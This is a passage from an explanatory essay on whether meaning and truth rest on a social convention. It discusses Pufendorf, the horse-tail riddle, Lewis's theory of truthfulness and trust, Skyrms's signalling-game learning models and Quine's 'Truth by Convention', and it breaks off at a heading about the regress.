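# Truth and Meaning as Norms of a Social Contract over the Exchange of Sentences

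## The idea of a tacit contract about words, and what it would have to explain

According to a social account of language, words mean what they do, and speakers are accountable for the truth of what they say, because of practices that people maintain with one another. The sound of the English word "cow" has no special connection to cows, and the French word "vache" works just as well. English speakers use "cow" for cows because other English speakers do. They object when someone uses the word to mean wolves, and also when someone uses it in its ordinary sense but falsely reports a cow in an empty field. Philosophers have often compared this arrangement to an unsigned contract. The comparison is old, as are doubts about how anyone could have entered into such a contract and how much of language it could explain.

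### Pufendorf's two duties

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf stated the idea early and carefully. He wrote about natural law, the duties people have whatever their governments enact. His 1673 handbook on the duties of man and citizen includes a short chapter, *On the Duty of the Users of Language*. He thought that anyone who speaks has two separate obligations.

One obligation is to use words as the language has fixed them. Pufendorf argued that sounds and letter shapes do not naturally stand for anything, since otherwise all languages would be identical. If each person called a thing by whatever name he pleased, nobody could tell what another person thought from his speech. The users of a language therefore need "a tacit convention, to designate a certain thing by a certain word", and everyone who speaks it has to go along. Pufendorf concluded that a speaker counts as having meant what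 his words indicate, even if he privately meant something else, because hearers have only the signs to go by. For example, a seller who says "the grey mare" has offered the grey mare, even if he had another horse in mind.

The other obligation Pufendorf describes, to reveal one's thoughts, holds only when there is a particular reason for it, because people are otherwise free to keep silent. He found three such reasons. The speaker may have agreed to share his thoughts, as a teacher does on taking a pupil. Natural law may require him to help someone, or to spare someone harm. Or the business in hand may be impossible without disclosure, as when two people draw up a contract. Where none of these applies, he may conceal what he thinks, or even say something different, if he gains by it and injures nobody's right. Pufendorf defines a lie as a deliberate misstatement of one's own opinion to a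 person who had a right to know it. Fables for children and false reports that protect state secrets are therefore not lies. Half-truths and secret mental reservations are still blameworthy when the hearer has a right to a clear answer.

This led him to separate two things that people call truth. Logical truth is "the conformity of words to things". Moral truth is the conformity of words to the speaker's thoughts, where the hearer has a right to them. A statement can easily have one without the other. If a horse dealer believes that a horse is lame but tells a buyer that it is sound, he has lied even if the horse turns out to be sound. A villager who sincerely misremembers the road and sends a traveller into a marsh has said something false but has not lied.

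The villager is the harder case for anyone who hopes to derive truth from a contract. He kept both of Pufendorf's obligations, since he used words with their established meanings and said what he thought, but the traveller will still correct him. So people also hold one another to a standard of getting things right. Neither obligation contains that standard, and Pufendorf's chapter does not explain where it comes from.

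### Sentences, propositions and the truth schema

A few terms help to say exactly what is missing. A *sentence* is a string of words that someone can utter, considered apart from what it means. "There is beer in the fridge", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, is a sentence. A *proposition* is what a speaker says by means of a sentence. A German speaker can say the same proposition with a different sentence, "Im Kühlschrank ist Bier". The *truth condition* of a sentence, as people use it in a given language, is how things must be for it to be true. In this example, the fridge in question must contain some beer.

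An *assertion* is the act of putting a sentence forward as true. A host makes an assertion when he tells a guest that there is beer in the fridge. Someone can express the same proposition without asserting it, by asking whether there is beer in the fridge or wishing that there were. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed a less obvious case, in which someone says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" and so utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce likewise distinguished "between a proposition and what one does with it".

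A *norm* is a standard by which people criticise or approve of what someone does. If the guest goes to the kitchen and finds only milk, the guest can fairly complain about the host, and that complaint relies on a norm. A mere regularity gives no grounds for complaint. Everyone breathes, but someone who holds their breath hasn't let anyone down. Philosophers disagree about whether norms are part of what assertion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative accounts, on which nobody could assert anything without norms, from descriptive accounts, which explain assertion by its psychological, social and linguistic features alone.

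The last idea is the *truth schema*, the pattern "'p' is true if and only if p". Replacing each p with a sentence gives, for example, "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The left side names the sentence by quoting it, and the right side uses it to talk about snow. This looks trivial only because both sides are in the same language. An English speaker describing German would say "'Schnee ist weiß' is true in German if and only if snow is white", and a person could learn some German from that. Deflationists about truth hold that the schema and its instances are all there is to say about truth. Their opponents think this leaves something out, and one candidate is the norm that the guest relied on.

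### Three questions and a horse's tail

With these terms it becomes clear that talk of a contract about words runs together three questions:

- Why does a sentence have the meaning it has?
- What makes a sentence with that meaning true?
- Why are speakers answerable to truth?

An old riddle separates the question about meaning from the question about truth. How many legs does a horse have if you call its tail a leg? Abraham Lincoln liked a version with a calf. *Lincoln quote sourced* (2007) reproduces a recollection in which a boy answers "Five" and is told that calling the tail a leg would not make it a leg.

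Imagine a language, Tail-English, that is exactly like English except that "leg" also applies to tails. The sentence "A horse has five legs" is false in English and true in Tail-English, though the horse is the same. The truth condition differs, since the English sentence requires five legs, while the Tail-English sentence requires only that the legs and tail total five. The boy slips into Tail-English halfway through the riddle, while the person who corrects him keeps speaking English. The slip is easy to make because the riddle first talks *about* the word "leg" and then *uses* it.

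Horses would therefore still have four legs if people called tails legs, but those people would speak truly when they uttered the sentence "Horses have five legs". These claims are consistent because the truth of a sentence depends on both the language and the world, and the riddle changes only the language. If a horse loses a leg in an accident, the world changes while the language stays the same. "This horse has four legs" becomes false, and no agreement about words will restore the leg, although people could agree to use the sentence for something else. A contract about words settles which language people speak. It is much harder to see how it could settle what the horse is like, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that convention does not make even the truths of logic true, although they look like the best candidates.

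Lincoln's use of the riddle is less clear-cut than the riddle itself. According to the September 1862 newspaper report that *If you call your dog's tail, a leg* (2019) reposts, he was answering religious leaders who wanted him to sign an Emancipation Proclamation at once, and his point was that it would not free anybody. But whether a person is legally free depends partly on what courts and officials recognise, whereas the number of a calf's legs does not. Money and property are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that convention may well account for most of the facts about who owns what, and that few philosophers would deny that claims about ownership are true or false. So some conventions help to make the world what it is, but they are still not conventions about words, since people could rename money tomorrow and go on paying with it.

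In *General Semantics* (1970), the American philosopher David Lewis drew a related distinction between two tasks. One is to describe possible languages as abstract systems that connect symbols with aspects of the world. English and Tail-English would both be such systems. The other is to describe the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the language of a particular population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he warned. A contract about words, if there is one, belongs with the social facts. It would explain why the people of Ohio speak English and not Tail-English, and it would take for granted that each system already assigns its sentences their truth conditions.

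Neither the riddle nor Lewis's distinction addresses why speakers are answerable to truth. When an actor on stage says "There is beer in the fridge" beside an empty prop, the sentence has its usual meaning and is false of the prop, but nobody in the audience has a complaint. A host who falsely says the same thing to a thirsty guest does owe the guest something. Since meaning and falsehood are present in both cases, the difference must also depend on something about the practice of assertion. The comparison with a contract looks more promising here than it does for the choice of words. Pufendorf tried to explain this obligation by what a hearer has a right to know, but he gives the hearer a right to the speaker's opinion, while the guest cares whether there is beer.

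### Agreeing on a language without having one

The oldest objection to such a contract is that it is impossible, because people need a language before they can agree on one. In Quine's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* reports it, conventions are agreements and agreements require language, so language must come before any convention and cannot result from one. Bertrand Russell had made the same point in 1921 with a joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet and resolve to call a cow a cow. He concluded that words must have acquired their meanings through some natural process that nobody yet understood.

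The Roman poet Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura*, made a similar argument against the story that one man had handed out names and taught them to the rest. Lucretius asked where this teacher would have got the idea of what words were for if nobody had yet used them, and how he would have made a crowd sit through lessons in noises that meant nothing to them. In Lucretius's own account, nature drove people to utter sounds, much as a hound snarls in one voice and fondles her puppies in another, and need and use shaped the sounds into names. Lucretius was following the Greek philosopher Epicurus. On the Epicurean view that Pontani (2023) describes, words grow from the natural impulses of each people, and common agreement comes in only at a second stage. That later role for agreement seems hard to deny, since people who can already talk can agree on a new word, as chemists do when they name an element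 and as hearers of the horse riddle are invited to do. The objection applies to the first words, and to any theory that tries to explain all meaning the way it explains the chemists' new name.

Rousseau, in his discourse on the origin of inequality, pressed the point about first words further than Lucretius had. He allowed that early humans could have used gestures for visible things and imitative sounds for audible ones. But to replace gestures with arbitrary sounds, they would have needed a common agreement, and he thought they would have needed speech to establish the use of speech. He also asked how a group that had somehow accepted sounds as signs for its ideas could have fixed the signs for ideas that have no object anyone can point to. The idea expressed by "if" is one example.

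Pufendorf was in a worse position here than most because he built so much on the agreement about words. *Pacts, Language and Property*, a chapter in a 2022 companion to his work, describes language in his system as the original social institution, logically prior to the agreements behind all the others.

The obvious defence is that Pufendorf's convention was tacit. People can consent by what they do, without convening, and Pufendorf allowed for such consent in his longer treatise, *Of the Law of Nature and Nations*, as did John Locke in his own work. But if a tacit agreement means that nobody explicitly agreed and things are otherwise as if they had, its defenders have to explain in what respects things are as if they had. Quine asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the imaginary agreement faces the same problem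 as a real one, since its parties would still need a language in which to deliberate.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already hinted at an answer in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that two men rowing a boat pull together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Each keeps the rhythm only because the other does. Hume called this a convention and traced it to a sense of common interest that each man has and recognises in the other. Such a rule can take hold slowly, as people learn from experience how inconvenient it is to break it. He then applied the idea to words: "In like manner are languages gradually establish'd by human conventions without any promise."

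Hume also had a reason for not explaining conventions by promises. He thought that promises themselves arise from human conventions, so a theory that explains every convention by a promise has the order backwards. This answers the first step of Quine's argument, because a convention need not be an agreement in words, even though agreements in words do require language. Lewis later built a full theory on that reply. Hume does say that people must express their sense of common interest to one another, but they need not use language to do so. A rower, for example, can show that he intends to row by rowing.

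Two rowers who row in time share a rhythm, but a rhythm has no truth condition. A tacit contract about words would still have to explain how a regularity in what people do could pair a sentence with one truth condition rather than another.

Rowing and property also differ in a way that Hume's passage makes easy to miss. Neither rower gains by pulling out of time, whereas a man who takes his neighbour's goods while the neighbour leaves his alone may gain a great deal. Hume himself thought the love of gain would destroy society if nothing restrained it. It is useful to keep the word *convention* for regularities like the rowing, which people keep to because they expect others to, and where another regularity (a slower stroke, say) would have served as well. A *social contract* is then a regularity that everyone prefers to having nobody keep to it, even if each person is tempted to break it.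 Pufendorf's duty to keep to usage looks like rowing. Even a liar has reason to observe it, because a lie works only if the hearer takes the words in their usual sense. His duty to reveal one's thoughts looks much more like respect for property. The rowing example therefore helps explain why people share a language more than why they tell the truth in it.

Any social account of meaning and truth must explain how people who use a word differently can still disagree, when they might seem only to be following different conventions. It must also allow for objectivity, so that a claim can be false even when everyone in the community accepts it.

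## How a convention can give sentences their meanings

David Lewis built his theory of language on regularities in which what people do depends on how things are in the world. Two rowers who keep time also follow a regularity, but whether a given stroke is right does not depend on anything outside the boat. Lewis presented the theory in his book *Convention* (1969) and revised it in the essay "Languages and Language", published in Gunderson's collection *Language, mind, and knowledge* (1975). The simplest case is one person signalling to another with lanterns.

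### One if by land, two if by sea

Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, use a story from Longfellow's poem about the American Revolution to explain how Lewis thought about signals. Paul Revere has to prepare for a British attack but cannot see which way the troops are coming, while the sexton of a Boston church can. The two men agree that the sexton will hang one lantern in the belfry if the British come by land, and two if they come by sea.

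Suppose that land and sea attacks are equally likely, that the sexton always knows which is coming, and that both men want only a defence that matches the attack. The sexton has four possible plans. He can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, do the reverse, always hang one, or always hang two. Revere also has four. He can prepare for a land attack when he sees one lantern and a sea attack when he sees two, do the reverse, always prepare for land, or always prepare for sea. The table gives the share of attacks that meet the right defence under each of the 16 pairs of plans.

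| Sexton's plan | Revere: land defence for one lantern, sea for two | Revere: sea defence for one lantern, land for two | Revere: always land defence | Revere: always sea defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs always succeed, two always fail, and twelve succeed half the time. In each of those twelve, the sexton hangs the same number of lanterns whatever he sees, or Revere ignores the lanterns, or both. Revere's response then doesn't depend on what the sexton saw, so the defence matches the attack only by luck.

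Each successful pair of plans is stable. Suppose the men use the code in the poem. If the sexton alone reverses his plan, their success rate falls from 1 to 0, and if he alone starts hanging the same number of lanterns every time, it falls to ½. The same holds for Revere. Game theorists call a combination of plans a Nash equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing alone, and here anyone who changed alone would do worse. The opposite code is equally stable, because swapping "one lantern" and "two lanterns" throughout both plans leaves the success rate at 1. Each man's only reason to follow one code rather than the other is that he expects his partner to follow it, so the choice between the codes is arbitrary.

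Revere and the sexton settled on their code by talking, which the first users of language could not have done. According to Lepore and Stone, Lewis answers that people facing such a problem for the first time do whatever occurs to them. Sometimes one option stands out to everyone and they succeed. That success sets a precedent, and after enough successes people expect one another to keep doing the same.

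The lantern signal answers part of the question that the example of the rowers left open. The sexton hangs one lantern when the British are coming by land, so a single lantern has something like a truth condition, and it would mislead Revere if they were coming by sea. But its meaning is very coarse, because one lantern could equally well mean "The British are coming by land" or "Prepare the land defences". Lepore and Stone make the same point about "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!", which people utter in the same circumstances to get the same response. Lewis thought that the rules of a whole language would distinguish the two meanings, because they have to build both out of words that also occur in countless other sentences. Lepore and Stone doubt that this is enough, since speakers often improvise meanings that no convention yet covers.

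### The six clauses

Nobody could set up a language one sentence at a time, as the sexton and Revere set up their code. Lewis treated a whole language, such as English or Tail-English, as a function from sentences to meanings. For simplicity, he took a sentence's meaning to be its truth condition. In Lewis's theory, a population uses a language L when it has a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in L. People are truthful in L when they try never to utter a sentence of L that is not true in L, and trusting when they expect others to be truthful in L.

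Lewis's 1975 definition of a convention has six clauses, which must hold nearly always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* sets them out for conventions in general and then for languages. Lewis meant them to cover a whole language at once, but Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, adapts them to a single sentence, which makes them easier to follow. An example is the sentence "The well is dry" in an English-speaking village.

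1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. Villagers try not to utter "The well is dry" unless the well is dry, and those who hear the sentence come to believe that it is.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform. Each villager expects the rest to use the sentence, and to take it, in this way.
3. This belief gives each person a reason to conform. A woman who wants to save her neighbour a wasted walk has a practical reason to choose this sentence, because he will take it to mean that the well is dry. Her neighbour's reason for believing her is evidence: people who utter the sentence usually do so when there is no water.
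4. People generally prefer everyone's conforming to almost everyone's conforming. Given that most of the village uses the sentence for a dry well, the others would rather that a newcomer did so too.
5. Some other regularity could have satisfied clauses 3 and 4. If most villagers had used "Le puits est à sec" for a dry well, each would have had the same sort of reason to use the French sentence and the same wish that others would.
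6. All of this is common knowledge. The villagers know that clauses 1 to 5 hold, know that everyone knows it, and so on.

Clause 1 connects sentences to the world. The villagers regularly use a sentence under a certain condition, and that condition is the sentence's truth condition. This is also why the people of Ohio, who avoid saying "A horse has five legs", count as speaking English and not Tail-English.

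Clauses 2 and 3 explain why the practice lasts. Past truthfulness leads people to expect more truthfulness, and that expectation gives them a reason to continue being truthful. Clause 4 fits the woman at the well better than it fits a liar. Lewis remarked that truthfulness is a social contract as well as a convention.

### How much speakers have to know

Clauses 5 and 6 together require speakers to know that some other language would have served them as well. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that this requires too much. In Speaks's version, a people believe that God gave them their language, and they have never met anyone who speaks another. They wrongly think that no other language is possible, but their words still have meaning.

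Real communities can come close to this. Jackman (1999), in *Convention and Language*, quotes the linguist Dan Everett on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who found it hard to grasp that Everett could speak their language. Even after years of his visits, they would discuss him in front of him and look astounded when he joined in. Jackman admits to a similar mistake. Until recently he thought "oww!" was the natural cry on bumping one's knee, and it had not occurred to him that people elsewhere might say something like "aiiii!".

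Clause 5 can also fail when everyone is well informed. *Language Use Without Conventions* describes a population whose laws severely punish the use of any language except the official one. People there might not want to switch even if everybody else did. The official language would then have no suitable alternative, even though they would still be speaking it.

Burge kept the requirement that there be an alternative, but dropped the requirement that people know about it. On his view, a regularity is conventional if people could have learned a different one that served much the same purpose without much more effort, whatever they believe about it. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed a still simpler account in *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998). For Millikan, a convention is a pattern that people copy from one another and keep copying largely because of precedent. They need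 not have beliefs about one another's beliefs, and most of them need not conform. Lepore and Stone mention the custom of handing out cigars when a baby is born. Few new parents do it now and nobody expects it of them, but people still recognise the gesture, just as they can still recognise a rare word.

Jackman thinks Burge's thin definition is too broad, since it would count any custom as a convention. He suggests that a convention is a practice people could sensibly maintain for Lewis's reasons after learning that it was arbitrary, even if they now maintain it out of habit or because they believe it is simply correct. By this definition, the Pirahã have linguistic conventions even if they don't think of them as conventions.

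This seems the best way to defend the clauses, but it changes what they explain. If people mostly speak as they do from habit, clauses 2 to 6 describe reasons they could have, and something else has to explain how their usage came to match. Honeybees show that the matching need not involve reasons. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance, and other bees use the dance's direction and length to find the flowers, though presumably no bee has expectations about what the others expect.

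### Signals from trial and error

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether creatures with no common knowledge could arrive at a code like Revere's. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) and *Signals* (2010), he studied what happens when individuals repeat what has worked without reasoning about one another, or when those who succeed leave more descendants.

In one model of trial and error, the sexton has an urn for land attacks and another for sea attacks. Each starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". When an attack comes, he draws a ball from the matching urn, hangs that number of lanterns, and puts the ball back. Revere has an urn for each number of lanterns, each starting with one ball for each defence, and draws in the same way. If the defence matches the attack, each man adds another ball like the one he drew to the urn it came from.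 Otherwise, they change nothing.

At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that the first attack comes by land, the sexton happens to draw "one lantern", and Revere happens to draw "land defence". The sexton will now hang one lantern for a land attack with probability ⅔, but for a sea attack still with probability ½. Revere will now prepare for land with probability ⅔ on seeing one lantern, and with probability ½ on seeing two. A short formula gives their overall chance of success. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the sexton hangs one lantern for a land attack and for a sea attack, and let *r* and *s* be the probabilities that Revere prepares for land on seeing one lantern and on seeing two. Then:

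chance of success = ½ + ½(*p* − *q*)(*r* − *s*)

After one lucky night both differences are ⅙, so the chance of success is 37/72, or about 51.4 percent. The gain is tiny, but it makes further gains more likely. In a sea attack, two lanterns now bring the right defence half the time and one lantern only a third of the time, so the sexton's sea urn will tend to fill with "two lanterns". The more his signals depend on the attack, the more Revere gains by heeding them, and the more Revere heeds them, the more the sexton gains by making them depend on the attack. If the two differences begin with opposite signs, each man's experience pushes him towards the other's code until one of them switches. Which code they settle on depends on early accidents.

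Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that in this game, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, urn learning leads to a perfect code with probability one. The same formula shows why selection can also produce a code in a large population. Almost any small imbalance gives an advantage to individuals who use or respond to the signals in one particular way.

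A population may not reach a perfect code when one state is much more common than the other. Suppose nine attacks in ten come by land. Revere can then succeed 90 percent of the time by always preparing for land. Preparing for the sea when he sees two lanterns would improve on this only if two lanterns were more than nine times as likely in a sea attack as in a land attack. A code that is just beginning to form will be much less reliable than that, so Revere does better to ignore the belfry. As long as he ignores it, the sexton gains nothing by signalling more clearly. A population that improves by small steps can therefore stay at 90 percent, even though a perfect code would give it 100 percent.

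Extra states and signals create another trap. Suppose the British might also come by river, all three routes are equally likely, and the sexton has three lanterns. He might hang one lantern for both land and sea, and either two or three for the river. Revere responds to one lantern by preparing for land half the time and for sea half the time, and he responds to two or three by defending the river. They always meet the river attack and meet each of the others half the time, so their success rate is ⅔. They would do better if both reserved two lanterns for the sea. But if only the sexton makes the change, Revere still responds to two lanterns by defending the river, and if only Revere does, he prepares for a sea attack when the sexton hangs two lanterns for the river.

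*Learning to signal* had solved only the smallest case, with two equally likely states and two signals. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) extended the analysis to other numbers of states and signals. The average success rate tends to rise and eventually settles, but it can settle below 1. The only links between a state and a signal that are certain to disappear are those where the state has another signal and the signal also serves another state. The code that works two-thirds of the time has no such link, so learning has a positive probability of ending there. Learning can't get stuck this way in the original game because it has no spare signal that could become a synonym.

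These models also depend heavily on common interest. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) divides games with two states, two signals and two acts into seven families according to their equilibria. One family has several equilibria in which the sender uses the same signal in both states but none in which the signals distinguish the states, so learners in such a game have no stable code to find.

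So a signal can be conventional without common knowledge. People may still arrive at some codes through common knowledge, as Revere and the sexton did. And people who understand that they are stuck at ⅔ can discuss the problem and change both plans at once.

### Does trust add anything?

In 1969 Lewis required only a convention of truthfulness. In 1975 he added trust, which is the hearer's side of the practice. Schwarz reports in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis made the change because a convention of language should coordinate speakers with hearers, and because a community may have members who never say anything.

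Schwarz found both reasons weak. Clause 2 already requires each person to believe that the others are truthful, and trust in L was supposed to be that belief. Even a silent member of the community can hold it. Someone who has never said anything false in Finnish only because they have never spoken it still doesn't count as a Finnish speaker, since they lack the right beliefs and preferences about what Finns say. Schwarz had to imagine rather far-fetched communities to get a convention of truthfulness without one of trust, such as one whose members all want general truthfulness, though some of them have no wish for people to expect it of one another.

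Schwarz later found a more serious gap. In *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, he imagines a neighbourhood where it is true that everyone waves a red flag whenever a tiger attacks, but only because there are no tigers. The neighbours can all expect one another to conform, and they may all agree that some signal for tigers would be useful. Lewis's clauses then seem to imply that they have a convention about red flags, which Schwarz calls silly. Similarly, a hearer may believe that someone will utter a sentence only if it is true just because the hearer is certain the person will never utter it. To take an utterance as evidence that the sentence is true, the hearer has to think the person is more likely to utter it if it is true than if it is false.

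If trust means taking utterances as evidence, it does add something, but Lewis's version of the requirement is too strong. Someone who hears that elephants are remote-controlled robots will conclude at most that the speaker thinks so. Schwarz therefore holds that trust needs a proviso about how reliable the speaker's opinions are. He also suggests that a convention should consist of conditional attitudes, such as preferring to wave the flag given that there is a tiger, so that people could not satisfy it merely by never meeting a tiger.

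### Sentences too long to use

Every natural language has sentences that, like the flag nobody waves, are never used. English has no longest sentence, so all but a finite number of its sentences are longer than anyone will ever utter. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer pointed out to Lewis that English speakers are therefore also truthful in a language that agrees with English on every sentence people use but assigns wild truth conditions to the rest. They never utter the rest, so they never utter them falsely. The convention therefore does not settle which of the two languages they speak.

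Lewis's first reply used the idea of evidence. Trust in L with respect to a sentence S requires this ratio to be greater than one:

probability that someone utters S, given that S is true in L ÷ probability that someone utters S, given that S is false in L

Two very small probabilities can still have a large ratio. John Hawthorne objected in 1990 that some sentences have exactly zero probability of being uttered, which leaves the ratio undefined. Lewis (1992) disagreed in *Meaning Without Use*, arguing that someone forced to choose would rather bet that a particular thousand-word sentence will be uttered than a particular million-word one, and that this preference would make no sense if both chances were zero.

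But Lewis gave up his reply anyway, for a better reason. Anyone who heard an enormously long and tangled sentence would suspect the speaker of filibustering, trying to set a record, or raving, and would hardly take it as an honest report. They would be almost as likely to hear the sentence if it were false as if it were true, so the ratio would be close to one, and English speakers would not be trusting in English for such sentences.

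Lewis finally settled on extrapolation. Use gives meanings to the sentences people use, those meanings reveal rules of grammar, and the rules give meanings to all the other sentences. One problem is that many sets of rules fit the used sentences equally well. Lewis's example starts with an ordinary grammar of English and adds that any expression with more than forty occurrences of "cabbage" means that God is great. Ordinary conversation provides no evidence against this rule. Lewis replied that such a grammar is "bent", that people easily tell bent rules from straight ones, and that going on in the same way means going on by straight rules. He admitted that a philosopher who relies on this difference to explain meaning cannot then define a straight rule as one that is short and simple to state in our language.

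Extrapolation also helps with sentences that people could easily utter. According to Speaks, Hawthorne raised the example "The number of trees in Canada is odd". Nobody could have good evidence for it, so hearing it would not make anyone more confident that the number was odd. On Lewis's view, the sentence gets its truth condition from the rules that govern its words in other sentences. In another example, devout theists use a sentence when Max likes cookies, and they believe that he likes cookies exactly when God knows that he does. Use alone hardly separates the two meanings, but the sentence has words for Max, liking and cookies, and none for God or knowing.

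Keiser (2021), in *On Meaning Without Use*, denies that unused sentences threaten the role of convention. Hawthorne had imagined two people who talk to each other without trouble, though their languages differ only in sentences too long for either to utter. Hawthorne took this as a case of two languages that conventions could not distinguish, but Keiser thinks the two people simply share the part on which their languages agree. If someone insists that grammar extends English beyond the sentences people use, Keiser's answer depends on where that grammar comes from. It may be the simplest pattern in the sentences people use, or a further set of conventions, and in both cases convention indirectly fixes the rest of the language. Or it may be a system in speakers' minds that explains which sentences they can produce and understand. In that case, those sentences are the ones that count as used,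 so no unused sentences are left to explain.

Keiser's argument shows that a theory of communication can leave out million-word sentences. Lewis's solution fits ordinary judgments about them better, since a linguist who works through such a sentence seems to be finding out what it already means. But on his solution, meaning depends on more than convention, because English speakers did not arrange among themselves what makes one rule straight and another bent.

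### Speakers who rely on other people

Some everyday words also seem to mean more than any convention among individual speakers could give them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. As Jackman points out, what Putnam might say about elms, such as that they are deciduous and do not have oak leaves, would be equally true in a language that swapped the two words, so his behaviour fits both languages. Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man's usage fits English less well than a language in which "arthritis" also covers his thigh complaint. Yet he accepts the doctor's correction, as if he had been speaking English all along and had made a mistake.

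Jackman considers three ways to defend Lewis. One is that truthfulness only requires trying to say what is true, which Putnam could do by asking the experts who fix what a word applies to. This works for someone who knows he is ignorant, but the patient sees no reason to ask. It also doesn't work for eighteenth-century speakers, who presumably meant water by "water" even though nobody at the time could have distinguished water from a chemically different liquid with the same look and taste.

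Lewis had suggested another defence for proper names, in which a name's reference depends on how the speaker acquired it, somewhat as the reference of "I" depends on who is speaking. Jackman replies that if words throughout the language worked this way, neighbours could share a language in Lewis's sense while the truth conditions of most of their sentences differed. It would then be hard to see what sharing a language was good for.

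The remaining defence is to say that Putnam intends to apply "elm" only to elms. That intention does pick out English, but Putnam can have it because he already speaks English, and the convention was supposed to explain how he came to speak it.

Jackman concludes that people share a language much as they share a project, by relying on one another to work out how to use its words correctly. This deference is too common to dismiss as an exception to clause 1. The objection is compatible with practices that fix meanings, but it counts against the idea that each person first has a complete set of meanings in mind and then joins a convention about which sounds to attach to them.

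### What "true in the language" takes for granted

Lewis's definition of truthfulness can use the phrase "true in L" without making his theory of meaning circular, because he defined the phrase without mentioning speakers. A sentence is true in L when the condition that L assigns to it is met, even if nobody speaks L. The convention explains why the villagers' sentence has the truth condition it has for them. This explanation assumes that the language assigns the condition and that the condition is either met or not.

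For a single sentence, we can leave out the word "true" and say that villagers try not to utter "The well is dry" unless they believe that the well is dry. Speaks's version does this. But a belief that the well is dry can be true or false, so the account still relies on the notion of truth, applied now to the belief instead of the sentence. Lewis accepted that. As Keiser reads him, he first explained what people's thoughts are about, without relying on conventions of language, and then explained what their words mean.

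Unlike Lewis's definition, the evolutionary models can explain how a signal comes to have a truth condition without assuming that anyone already has thoughts with truth conditions. Their rules for drawing and adding balls do not involve truth, belief or meaning. Once the sexton and Revere have a stable code, an onlooker can work out that one lantern is correct when the attack comes by land by noticing when the sexton hangs it and which defence then succeeds. The signal's meaning is still coarse, because one lantern remains as much an order as a report. In the code that succeeds two-thirds of the time, the most one lantern could report is that the British are coming by land or by sea.

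But the modeller has to decide at the start which states there are and which defence succeeds in each. The British come by land or by sea regardless of what hangs in the belfry, and the signal is true if it matches their route. The models explain the match between signals and states, but which state obtains doesn't depend on the code, just as in Lewis's theory. If the sexton hangs the wrong number of lanterns, the defence fails and neither man adds a ball to an urn, but nothing in the models represents Revere's right to complain to him.

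## Whether a convention can make a sentence true

A lantern signal is correct only if the British come the way it indicates, and no code settles which way they come. Some sentences seem to be different. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true however many people marry, and "Either snow is white or it isn't" is true whatever colour snow is, so nobody goes out to check. Perhaps conventions about how to use the words are enough to make these sentences true, whatever the world is like.

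### The positivists' proposal

The logical positivists, a group of scientifically minded philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, took this view of logic and mathematics. They wanted to explain how people can know such truths without relying on experience, and why those truths could not have been false. Earlier philosophers had often credited people with a special faculty of intuition, but Boghossian (1996) remarks in *Analyticity Reconsidered* that nobody has ever described it satisfactorily. If the truths come from rules for using words, people need no such faculty to know them. Warren's handbook chapter *Logical Conventionalism* traces the full view to work by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Rudolf Carnap in the early 1930s. A. J. Ayer, an Oxford philosopher who had attended the Vienna meetings, then made it famous in a bestselling book.

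English speakers use "bachelor" for an unmarried man, so "All bachelors are unmarried" is a short way of saying "All unmarried men are unmarried". "Either snow is white or it isn't" doesn't depend on a definition of this kind. The positivists thought people give "or" and "not" their meanings by accepting every sentence of the form "Either p or not p", along with certain others. Philosophers call this *implicit definition*. On this view, anyone who rejected one of these sentences would only show that they were using the words differently.

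### Quine's attempt to build logic from conventions

Quine examined the proposal in *Truth by Convention* (1936). He began with definitions, which only carry truth from one sentence to another. The definition of "kilometre" makes "Kilimanjaro is more than five kilometres high" true only because the mountain is more than five thousand metres high. Similarly, the definition of "bachelor" makes "All bachelors are unmarried" true only because "All unmarried men are unmarried" is already true. The latter is a truth of logic, so the proposal succeeds only if conventions can also make the truths of logic true.

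Quine then built the best version he could. Suppose that "if" and "not" are meaningless marks, and that people give them meaning by declaring certain sentences that contain them true. They can't do this one sentence at a time, because there are infinitely many logical truths. Their conventions have to be general, and Quine offered three, which are easier to read with brackets:

1. Every sentence of the form "If (if p then q), then (if (if q then r), then (if p then r))" is true.
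2. Whenever one sentence is true, and the sentence "If the first, then the second" is also true, the second is true.
3. Every sentence of the form "If p, then (if not p, then q)" is true, and so is every sentence of the form "If (if not p, then p), then p".

These are enough to generate every logical truth that depends only on "if" and "not", and also those that depend on "and" and "or", which Quine defined from the other two. His example was "If time is money, then time is money". With T for "time is money", the derivation goes like this:

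- (a) If T, then (if not T, then T). This comes from convention 3.
- (b) If (if not T, then T), then T. This also comes from convention 3.
- (c) If (a), then (if (b), then (if T, then T)). This comes from convention 1.
- (d) If (b), then (if T, then T). This comes from convention 2, applied to (a) and (c).
- (e) If T, then T. This comes from convention 2, applied to (b) and (d).

It looks as if five lines have produced a truth of logic from nothing but decisions about words.

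### The regress

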